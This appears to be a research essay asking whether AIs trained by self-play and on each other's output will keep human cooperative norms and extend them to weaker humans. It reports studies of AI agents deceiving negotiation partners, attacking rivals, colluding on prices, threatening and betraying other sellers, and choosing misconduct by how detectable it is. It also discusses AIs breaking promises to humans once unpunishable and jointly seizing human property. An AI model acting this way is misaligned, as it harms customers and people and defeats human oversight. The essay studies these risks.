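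Training on a fairly small set of examples changed how the models behaved in quite different situations. In one test, two AI sellers repeatedly set prices. When the prompt encouraged them to keep prices high, the unmodified GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version priced well below that level. GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate helped the other seller but hurt customers, so preserving the cooperation a model starts with is not always desirable.

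Developers can train against predation only when they notice it. If they catch half the raids, the average raid still earns 3.5, which is more than a trade. Training would then increase raiding from 5% to 8% with λ at 1, and from 5% to 13% with λ at 0.5. At these payoffs, training reduces raiding only if developers catch more than two-thirds of raids.

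## What do AIs learn when they learn from each other?

When developers train an AI on a fixed reward, they decide how much it gains from raiding others. In self-play, where an AI trains against copies of itself, that gain also depends on how the copies respond. Raiding earns less reward if they retaliate and more if they give in. Because the copies are learning too, the most rewarding behavior keeps changing during training. The most serious limit on the argument that AIs would inherit human norms is that an AI could learn a full set of habits for dealing with others this way, and people might not share any of them.

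### Why self-play works in chess

In a two-player zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A program that favours rock will lose to copies of itself that learn to favour paper, which will lose to copies that favour scissors. The only strategy that no copy can exploit is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. A program that does this breaks even on average against anyone, including people it has never played.

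John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. One player has a strategy that wins at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that loses at most v on average. If self-play finds such a strategy, it doesn't matter where the opponent learned to play. Programs could therefore learn chess and Go entirely by playing themselves and still beat the best people.

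The guarantee disappears when players can gain by cooperating. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A population that learns together will settle on one side, and either side works. But a driver from a population that keeps left will score 0 among drivers who keep right, however long it has trained.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that agents that learned to cooperate by talking, without any human data, would almost certainly not end up speaking English. There may be many workable conventions, and people use only a few of them.

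### Offers of 50 and offers of 20

Conventions can also determine how much each side gets. Suppose two populations of AIs learn to play the ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. In one, proposers offer 50 and responders reject anything less. In the other, proposers offer 20 and responders reject anything less.

Self-play could settle on a usual offer of either 20 or 50, because both conventions are stable. Where the usual offer is 20, a proposer who offers 19 gets nothing, and one who offers 21 gives away a point unnecessarily. A responder who holds out for 30 also gets nothing, because nobody offers that much. The same reasoning applies at 50.

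Now suppose these AIs deal with people who reject anything under 30. People accept offers from the AIs that offer 50, but when an AI offers 20, the person rejects it and both get nothing, even though other AIs have always accepted that offer.

Further training would correct this only if the AIs met enough people. If a share h of an AI's partners are people, offering 20 to everyone earns it 80(1 − h) on average, and offering 30 to everyone earns it 70. Offering 30 therefore earns more only if h is more than one in eight. If one partner in twenty is a person, the AI earns 76 by offering 20, so it will learn to offer 20 even though people refuse it. An AI that can tell people from AIs would do better still by offering people 30 and everyone else 20, but it would be paying people more only because they refuse lower offers.

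Low offers also have an advantage in self-play. When the usual offer is 20 and nobody offers 10, responders lose nothing by being ready to reject 10. But if proposers occasionally try 10, responders get 10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Training on points alone would gradually teach responders to accept, and then teach proposers to offer less. People resist this because many of them would rather lose the money than accept an insult, but an AI rewarded only for its own winnings has no such reason to refuse.

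A language model, however, enters self-play with habits it learned from people, so it might begin with offers of 40 or 50 and stay there. Programs that play Diplomacy are a good test of whether starting with human habits is enough to preserve them.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at once. A unit usually needs another unit's support to take a province, so players need allies, although only one can win outright. In the version used here, players could not send messages and had to signal through their moves.

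In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without using any human games. DORA beat top human players in a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck.

In seven-player games, the results depended on which program was in the majority. Bakhtin and colleagues put one program into games with six copies of another, so equally successful players would each score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The two DORAs had the same training but different random starts.

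| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORAs did badly in games with each other, so a difference in skill cannot fully explain the results. They seem to have learned incompatible conventions. In a joint attack, for example, one unit has to move and another has to support exactly that move. It may not matter which unit does which, but the attack fails if the two players expect different things.

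The human-trained program scored only a tenth as much among DORAs as DORA did among human-trained programs. DORA's greater skill probably explains part of this gap. But the result is a bad sign for people if they become a small minority in an economy run mostly by AIs that learned from one another.

Starting from human games made a difference. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program that started from an earlier network trained on human games and kept choosing from the moves that network generated. They also stopped its training early. It scored 36.3% in games with six SearchBots, but only 3.2% in games with six DORAs.

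The advantage mostly vanished when nothing kept the program close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* tested several programs against a mixed pool of others. DORA scored 13%, and a program that started from human games and then trained freely against itself scored 15%. The Diplodocus programs, which were penalized throughout training for departing from human play, scored 28% and 29%. Without the penalty, programs moved further from human play as training went on.

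The programs then played in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus scored an average of 27% and 26%, while DORA scored 13%, about the same as an ordinary player. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

This is both encouraging and worrying for the inheritance argument. An AI can learn from self-play and remain a good partner for people, but starting with human data was not enough for the Diplomacy programs. They remained good partners only when their developers kept their behavior close to that of humans. Being a good partner also helped Diplodocus beat the people who cooperated with it.

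### Negotiators that drifted from human language

An older experiment shows something similar in conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues recorded 5,808 negotiations between people over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, but the players valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

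The researchers, most of whom worked at Facebook, first trained a model to imitate these conversations and found that it compromised too readily. They then rewarded it for its score in negotiations with a copy of itself. When both copies kept learning, they drifted away from human language. The researchers solved this by freezing one copy and training the other to imitate people again after every four reward-based updates.

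They also built a version that planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. In negotiations with people, the models did as follows:

| Training | Model's average score | Person's average score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reward | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, reward and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the frozen imitator, the planning version scored 8.3 to the imitator's 4.2 and reached a deal 94% of the time. It reached far fewer deals with people, presumably because they were less willing to give in, so its tougher bargaining gained it nothing overall. People also scored 1.6 points less with it than with the pure imitator. An AI that learned to offer 20 would have a similar problem when it met people who insist on 30.

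The models also learned to deceive, pretending to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues note that people in the recorded negotiations were generally honest, and that nobody designed the models to bluff. People know this trick, so the data may have included a few examples. Imitation alone would have kept it rare, but training a model to raise its score can make it more common.

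In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the same game with GPT-3.5, which had learned from far more human text. In each round of training, copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average. After ten rounds, the agreement rate had risen from 6.8% to 96.4% between copies and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people.

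Self-play had therefore made the model a better partner for people, and it still spoke English. But the model could barely follow the rules at first, and most of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. Ten rounds is also very little training. When the researchers rewarded both players for their combined score, the model's results with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

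In a strictly competitive version, each player's reward was its own score minus the other's. The model got better at reaching agreements with its copies, but it did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach deals with people. This is surprising because self-play should be most reliable in zero-sum games. But it is guaranteed to work against new opponents only if it finds a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a model that imitates its own better games may never find one.

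### Fighting over apples

Self-play can also produce violence without any human example. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind put two agents in a game called Gathering. Agents earned one point for each apple they collected, and the apples grew back after a while. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a time. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

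The agents learned from scratch over 40 million steps. They attacked more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if both were close when one caught the prey. Hunting together was the harder skill there, and larger networks made the wolves more cooperative. This counts against Viteri's idea that competence leads to cooperation, because greater ability helped the agents learn whichever skill was harder, and that was sometimes attacking.

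These agents had nothing to sell each other, so Gathering can't show whether they would have preferred trade. Researchers still use the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the strategies for Gathering and for Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody gives up points to clean a river.

### Trade without human data

If agents that have never seen human conduct can learn to trade, trade alone is poor evidence that an AI has inherited our norms. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) created a world of apple farmers and banana farmers. Apple farmers picked apples easily but rarely succeeded in picking bananas, and they earned 8 points for eating a banana but only 1 for an apple. The reverse was true for banana farmers. Sixteen agents each learned for about 800 million steps, with ten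 in each game.

The agents learned to specialise and to exchange fruit. When the researchers made one fruit more common, its price usually fell. When they divided the map into regions with different prices, some agents became merchants, buying where a fruit was cheap and selling where it was expensive.

But trade arose only under narrow conditions. Agents posted offers such as one apple for two bananas, and when two nearby offers were compatible, the game swapped the fruit automatically, so no agent could take a payment without giving something in return. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with the simpler actions of dropping fruit or giving it away, agents almost immediately stopped using those actions. An agent that gave away an apple had no assurance of getting anything back.

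Trade also depended on hunger. Agents normally lost points if they went too long without eating, so they carried spare fruit, which they could try exchanging. Without this penalty, they made almost no trades, because they mostly grew what they wanted and ate it at once. Agents with an older learning algorithm also failed to trade, even with the hunger penalty and automatic swaps.

These agents failed largely because they didn't discover how to trade. They never practised dropping and giving goods enough to find out whether others would cheat them. Johanson and colleagues think people would have worked out how to trade with the same simple actions. A language model would have the same advantage, since it has already learned from human text what a bargain is. Human data could therefore make AIs much more likely to trade with each other, even if it didn't make them averse to theft.

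The automatic swap works like a court that enforces every contract perfectly and for free. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract rights than for the idea that AIs would trade without law.

The agents' prices could also be arbitrary. In one variant, where agents could accept another's offer directly, the population happened to settle on prices that favoured banana farmers. They earned almost 1,500 points per game and apple farmers little more than 1,000, although neither role had a built-in advantage. In another variant, where offers had to match exactly, agents often kept trading one apple for one banana even after one fruit had become scarcer. A town that sold power to AIs with such a convention might get a poor price unrelated to what the power was worth.

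### Trust from self-interest

Buying often requires trust, because one side has to pay or deliver before the other does. Economists study this with the trust game, in which a player decides how much of a stake to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return.

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, worked out what a purely self-interested sender should do. Suppose the stake is 1, the player sends a share r, and the experimenter multiplies it by K. With probability q the partner returns a share a of what it received, and otherwise it returns nothing. The sender can then expect

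(1 − r) + r·aqK = 1 + r(aqK − 1).

If aqK is more than 1, each point sent brings back more than one, so the player should send everything. If it is less than 1, the player should send nothing.

Simulated agents learned this. With K at 3 and a partner who returned half the money half the time, aqK was 0.75, and they learned to send nothing. When the partner returned all the money half the time, aqK was 1.5, and they learned to send everything. A related abstract, *AI Agents Learn to Trust*, concludes that trust can arise "from pure self interest". However, the partner in *Towards Machines that Trust* followed a fixed rule rather than learning. The agents learned when to gamble, but the experiment doesn't explain why a partner would deserve their trust.

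In *Decoding trust* (2023), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues let both sides learn. Trust and trustworthiness emerged when agents gave enough weight to past experience and to future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes the same conditions as a small learning rate and a large discount factor. With a small learning rate, one bad deal does not erase what an agent learned from many good ones. The discount factor sets the weight on future rewards, as w does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

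Patience made agents more trustworthy in the trust game but more aggressive in Gathering. This is because a cheated partner in the trust game can stop sending money, while a rival removed from Gathering leaves its apples behind. A patient AI would therefore have good reason to deal honestly with a town that keeps producing something it needs, but it might have equally good reason to get rid of a town that only occupies a useful river.

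### Conventions among language models

Language models can form new conventions without further training. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models interacted repeatedly with no central direction. In one, by Ashery and colleagues, populations of models settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases that the models did not show individually. In another, models competing in a market divided it up among themselves without being told to collude.

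A small asymmetry in how models respond to disagreement could explain how unbiased individuals form a biased group. Suppose models have to agree on a name, A or B, and are equally likely to choose either at first. When two models disagree, the one that said B switches to A 30% of the time, and the one that said A switches to B 20% of the time. Testing each model's first choice wouldn't reveal this asymmetry. But every disagreement shifts the population slightly towards A on average, so a large population will almost always end up using A.

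Tests of single models could miss a convention about prices or theft in the same way. Lee and colleagues conclude that making each agent behave well in isolation does not guarantee that a population of them will behave well.

Models can also influence each other for the better. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had 225 agents choose where to live among nine blocks with room for 50 each. Everyone was best off if each block held 25 agents, but a block with more than 25 was more pleasant than one that fell short by the same number. With 30 agents in one block and 20 in another, an agent that moved from the emptier block to the fuller one raised its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88 but lowered the two blocks' total satisfaction from 43.0 to 41.7.

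Some models, including o1-mini and o3-mini, tended to make selfish moves, but did so less when the agents shared a message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models usually put the group first with or without the board. The board also selected among norms, because agents could like each other's messages and the half of the messages with the fewest likes disappeared after every round. But the agents did not invent their concern for the group, since they had already been prompted to consider everyone's welfare.

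The models' underlying networks stayed the same in all these experiments. Such a convention exists only in what the agents can read, so it would normally disappear when the agents started afresh. It could become a lasting disposition if developers trained later models on records of the interactions.

### How much of current training is like this?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AIs should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, rather than from people. They argue that human data can no longer drive rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and programming. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million of its own.

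Silver and Sutton would still let people decide which results to reward, such as better exam marks or a healthier heart rate. But people would then influence an AI through the goals they set, and much less through their example. An AI rewarded for keeping a factory running would learn from experience how to get electricity, and it might be rewarded whether or not it paid for it.

Developers have already moved some way in this direction. Language models still begin with human text, but when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". That phrase describes the amount of computing used, not how much the training changed the model's dispositions. Developers publish too little to show what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning across the industry.

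Much of this training, such as solving mathematics problems, involves no other agents to steal from or bargain with. Liu and colleagues tested seven stages of Nemotron-Cascade for cooperation, and none of those stages consisted of playing against copies of the model. So current models learn a lot from experience but, as far as published methods show, less from each other. That could change quickly as companies put large numbers of agents to work together, because their interactions will produce plenty of training material.

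### What would AIs pass on to their successors?

Hanson expects AIs that help build better AIs to pass on features such as markets and law. Whether they do depends on how each new model gets its dispositions.

Developers might copy an old model's norms by starting the new model from the old one's network. The new model would begin with all the old one's habits, but further training could change them. If a norm has a 95% chance of surviving each generation, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. At 99%, its chance of surviving ten is about 90%. Ten generations of AI models might take only a few years, compared with more than two centuries for humans. OpenAI's Mini models already lost most of their cooperation in Affonso's games within two generations.

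Competition might instead determine which norms spread, if companies keep and copy whichever AIs earn the most. Suppose AIs that trade earn 3, AIs that raid earn 5, and each kind multiplies in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of traders to raiders then falls by 40% every generation. If 95% of AIs are traders at the start, about 60% are traders after five generations and about 10% after ten.

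If courts reduced the earnings from raiding to 2, the ratio of traders to raiders would grow by half each generation. Traders would then rise from 5% of AIs to 75% in ten generations. When competition determines which norms spread, incentives matter more in the long run than what the first AIs inherited. A norm could still last a long time if it reduced its holders' earnings only slightly. If traders earned 2% less than raiders, their share would take about 146 generations to fall from 95% to half.

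Hanson could reply that people select the AIs and prefer ones that respect human laws. This is a good reply as long as people are the main customers. If most of an AI's customers are other AIs, it will earn more by following their norms.

Developers can also train a new model on examples written by an old one. What the new model inherits depends on which examples they use. Claude Mythos 5 correctly judged that an attack would harm a real person, but attacked anyway when working on its task. A successor trained on its judgements might learn to condemn such attacks, while one trained on records of its work might learn to carry them out.

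Filtering out the bad examples may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference carried over when both models had started from the same or a very similar base model. Such hidden transmission would help Hanson's case if the old model had good norms, but it could also pass on bad ones.

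Fresh human data could limit the drift. Suppose people typically offer 45 in the ultimatum game, and each generation of AIs lowers its offers by 5 through dealing with other AIs. A new model then learns partly from people and partly from its predecessor, and its offer is the weighted average of the two. If s is the human share, offers eventually settle at

45 − 5(1 − s)/s.

If half the data came from people, AIs would end up offering 40. If a fifth did, they would offer 25, too little for the people who reject anything under 30. If developers used human data only for the first model, offers would keep falling until something else stopped them. The real rate of drift is unknown, and offers might even drift upwards, but the Diplomacy programs followed the same pattern. Programs that started from human play moved away from it unless developers kept tying them to it.

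## Would AIs that cooperate with each other extend their norms to weaker humans?

Every norm protects a particular set of parties. The merchants of the Atlantic slave trade honoured contracts with each other but gave no such protection to the people they bought. AIs could likewise pay each other for electricity and still seize a town's dam. In that case, the fourth premise of the inheritance argument, that the disposition to trade extends to parties much weaker than the AI, would be false even if the other three were true.

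On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think the risk of looking like a thief to other AIs would not stop an AI from robbing people. They reason that people who see a man take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbours. Humans protect animals, such as pets, only as far as human values and tastes require. Two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

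The farmer, though, learned his norms from other people and not from hens, whereas AIs learn theirs from us. However, human writing supports two different rules about who can own things. One is that humans can and animals can't, and the other is that only the most capable beings can. Humans have always been the most capable beings, so almost everything people have written fits both rules equally well. Only the first rule would protect the town from a more capable AI. Some laws favour that rule. A baby can inherit a house, and courts appoint guardians to look after the property of adults who can't do it themselves. But these cases are a small part of what a model reads, and people wrote the laws for their own children and relatives.

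### A promise made while weak

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against relying on an AI that promises, while people can still switch it off, to treat them well later. They argue that once the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, it is in the last round of its game with humanity and gains nothing by keeping its word.

People do sometimes keep promises even when their reputation is not at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to natural selection. The rewards of honesty come mainly through reputation, and much later, so it was hard for selection to find genes that would make people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve. They doubt that gradient descent will produce the same general distaste in AIs.

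A model trained on human text may not need to, since it learns from people who already have the distaste. Some Claude models cooperated more than half the time in the last round of Affonso's games, though the points were worthless. But Barnett also argues that gradient descent shapes a network more directly than natural selection shapes a mind, which may count against him here. If natural selection made people generally honest because it was too crude to build in the exceptions, gradient descent might be precise enough to build them into an AI.

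Powerful groups have kept some promises to weaker ones and broken others. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. An AI's promise would therefore be worth something if people could tell whether it was the kind of AI that keeps its promises.

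Yudkowsky and Soares compare accepting an AI's promise to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if at least 80% of the cars work. If dealers notice that he can't tell, they will bring out the broken ones, and he will have to refuse the honest dealers as well. Similarly, people might have to turn down an AI that would have kept its promise.

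Two AIs may be able to check whether they can trust each other. In a 2014 paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a program called FairBot, which plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's code. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even if their code is quite different. Real AIs would probably not work by formal proof, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable ones to find some way to inspect each other's minds, or to build a third AI that both can trust. People can't read a neural network well enough to take part, so this reason for AIs to keep their word to each other wouldn't extend to us.

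Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but they expect that a superintelligence would not. It might feel no more bound by promises it made when it was younger than an adult feels by promises made at age four. If AIs gain power gradually, people could at least watch whether they keep small promises before relying on large ones. However, this would not expose a patient AI that kept all its earlier promises while planning to break the last one.

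### The old and the obsolete

Barnett first replies by comparing humans to the elderly, whom the young could rob but do not. He expects the same restraint from AIs for a cultural reason, that they will inherit our norm, and a practical one, that they too will become obsolete.

The cultural reason depends on whether AIs would see humans as their elderly. Most people love at least one old person, and old people can vote, which makes them much less helpless than their physical weakness suggests. AIs wouldn't have parents to love, and perhaps wouldn't need human votes. Affection for the old also hasn't done much to protect other species, as farmers who looked after their own parents have sent old horses to slaughter.

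The practical reason could persuade even an AI with no affection for anyone. Suppose each generation of AIs could gain 20 by robbing everyone less capable, and would lose 50 if the next generation robbed it. Each generation would want its successors to have a norm against robbery, but its own restraint helps only if the successors respond to it, by sparing those who spared others or by copying what they did. If the chance of this is q, and successors otherwise rob it, restraint avoids an expected loss of 50q but gives up a gain of 20, so it is worthwhile only if q is at least 0.4.

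A generation that expects to have no successors has no such reason for restraint. The generation before it can then expect to lose its property however well it behaves, so it has no reason for restraint either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Uncertainty about when progress will end would help, as long as each generation thinks another is likely enough to follow.

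The chain can also hold without protecting people. AIs could easily tell humans from old AIs, so they could adopt the rule that nobody robs older AIs. This rule would protect every AI in its old age as well as a rule that covers everyone, and it would let them take the dam. The chain would protect humans only if later AIs took robbing a human as evidence that an AI would also rob other AIs, and Yudkowsky and Soares use their example of the hen to deny that AIs would make this inference.

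Barnett's best answer is probably that the law would already protect all owners. To exclude humans, AIs would have to reopen the question of who counts as an owner, and a model with an unusual design or an unpopular developer might worry that it would be excluded next. Suppose humans own 20% of all wealth and AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's holdings would grow by a quarter, so an AI should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a later rule change will cost it everything. But the line between humans and AIs is about the most obvious one available, so AIs could reasonably expect the exclusions to stop there.

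Barnett also suggests that people may enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unrealistic that enhanced humans could compete with superintelligences, but people might not have to compete. It might be enough for some of them to be hard to distinguish from AIs, since a rule against humans owning property would then threaten some AIs too. People who preferred to stay as they are would still be easy to identify as human.

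### Humans can negotiate

Barnett's other main reply is that people, unlike wild animals, can talk, plan, organise and make contracts. AIs would therefore find it easier to include us in their institutions, even if we contributed little to the economy.

Unlike animals, humans can negotiate with a stronger party. A builder who needs a forest can't buy it from its birds, even if they want to, and so has no peaceful way of getting it from them, whereas an AI that wants a dam can make the affected town an offer. But being able to sign a contract doesn't give the other side a reason to honour it. The United States signed a treaty with the Sioux in 1868 and later broke it. Very fast AIs might also find it tedious to negotiate with people, although they could leave an existing contract in force with very little effort.

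Barnett adds that there is rarely much reason to harm weak groups, even though it is easy. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. He expects that as humans lose influence, AIs will similarly lose interest in opposing them. This is reasonable as long as the conflict is about power. It is less reassuring when the weak group lives on something valuable, since hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land.

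Byrnes objects that without a real concern for humans, AIs could all gain by agreeing to wipe us out and divide what we own. The rule of law would then give them no reason to hold back, because nobody whose cooperation they need would be worse off. They would still have to divide the proceeds without fighting, which would be easier for AIs that cooperate well. The norms that Barnett hopes AIs will have among themselves could therefore also make it easier for them to rob us.

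Barnett allows that something like extortion could happen, but he doubts it would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs will make the economy so much larger. He says he hasn't fully defended this view. Suppose people would have had 100 without AIs, and AIs raise total wealth to 1,000. If people keep 3% of it, the most that the much weaker side kept in the earlier bargaining example, they have 30. Total wealth would have to be more than 33 times what it would have been without AIs for people to come out ahead. Growth that large may be possible over a long period, but relying on it for a comfortable retirement would be risky, and a larger economy wouldn't help people if AIs killed them.

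### Shared limits that AIs may not share

Goldstein has a different worry, which applies even when humans and AIs are about equally powerful. He argues that peace between humans depends on a "fragile web of institutions" and shared reference points, many of which may not exist between humans and AIs.

He takes the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people must each name a positive number and win a prize only if they name the same one, both tend to say 1 because each expects the other to think of it, even though 7 would win the prize just as well. Schelling argued that armies limit wars in much the same way, stopping at a river or a coastline, or refraining from using gas, because each side can see where the other is likely to stop.

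In Goldstein's example, two sides at war each get a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side that thinks the other will hold back with probability q expects 0.4q from limiting the war and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from total war. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but holding back is better for each only if q is more than one half.

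Between human armies, that confidence often comes from symmetry, because each side has civilians, cities and prisoners to lose. An AI may have none of these. If any AI can do both civilian and military work, it may be impossible to tell civilian AIs from military ones. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so that people could not attack the AIs without killing their own civilians. An AI might not regard nuclear weapons as special. Even tit-for-tat requires some agreement on what counts as an equivalent response, and it isn't obvious what an AI would regard as equivalent to the loss of a town.

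An AI trained on human text would at least learn our focal points, which gives the inheritance argument some support. But it could learn that people treat using nuclear weapons as a line not to cross without treating it that way itself. The models in Payne's simulated crises had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about the nuclear taboo, yet they used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. An AI that learned about civilians would also still have none of its own to protect.

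Goldstein's remedies mostly try to create the missing symmetry. He suggests clearly separating civilian from military AIs, giving AIs bodies, and perhaps giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing a price list for a war. The list might match each human city to a computing cluster that AIs would lose if they destroyed the city. This would deter only an AI that could not keep copies of itself elsewhere.

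Goldstein also wants more trade between humans and AIs, and democratic institutions that include AIs, either in existing countries or in a state of their own. He suggests building AIs with very different designs and attaching them to different human states, to make it harder for them to act together. These proposals partly conflict, because a state of their own would give AIs a very good way to organise. Attaching AIs to human states seems safer for people, since it would put humans and AIs on the same side of at least some borders.

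### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

AIs could cooperate with each other at people's expense without going to war. For example, if two sellers keep their prices high, each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the sellers are cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

Language models can collude on prices without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment by Fish and colleagues in which model sellers reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into a model's reasoning and then continued the game, the model charged more, which suggests that reasoning about retaliation partly caused the high prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot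 Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the level expected from competition.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared the cheapest models of four developers. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee measured the share they captured of the monopoly rent, the extra profit they could make by pricing as a single company. Markets of Claude or Gemini sellers captured 72% to 79% of it, and markets of DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. GPT sellers captured none, but customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

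Mixing different models did not reliably protect customers. Gemini started with the highest prices and made mixed markets more collusive, while Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did and made mixed markets less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

A simple instruction can work much better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the cost of production. So the models can treat customers well when told to, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

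### The vending machine cartels

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models more freedom to behave badly. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Their conduct has changed a great deal from one Claude model to the next:

| Model | Response to price-fixing |
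|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Refused, citing ethics |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Formed a cartel; bottled water rose to $3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the same simulations |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 Arena games |
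| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part |

The Opus 4.6 cartel comes from a report by Futurism, and the other results come from Andon Labs. The gap between 4 and 9 runs out of 12 could be due to chance, but the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much harder to dismiss as chance. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 once raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they broke such agreements. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment.

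*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as market stabilisation. It was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depended on how easy an act was to detect, not on how much harm it did.

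Cartel members did not reliably keep their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which the models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers each sold 100 bottles at $2.15, each would make $65, but a seller that charged $2.14 and took all 300 sales would make $192.

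Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, reports that Claude Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight and that it accused Sol of manipulation. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty. So the models did appeal to norms, but only about how sellers should treat each other. Their agreement had been made at the customers' expense, and the customers were better off once Sol broke it.

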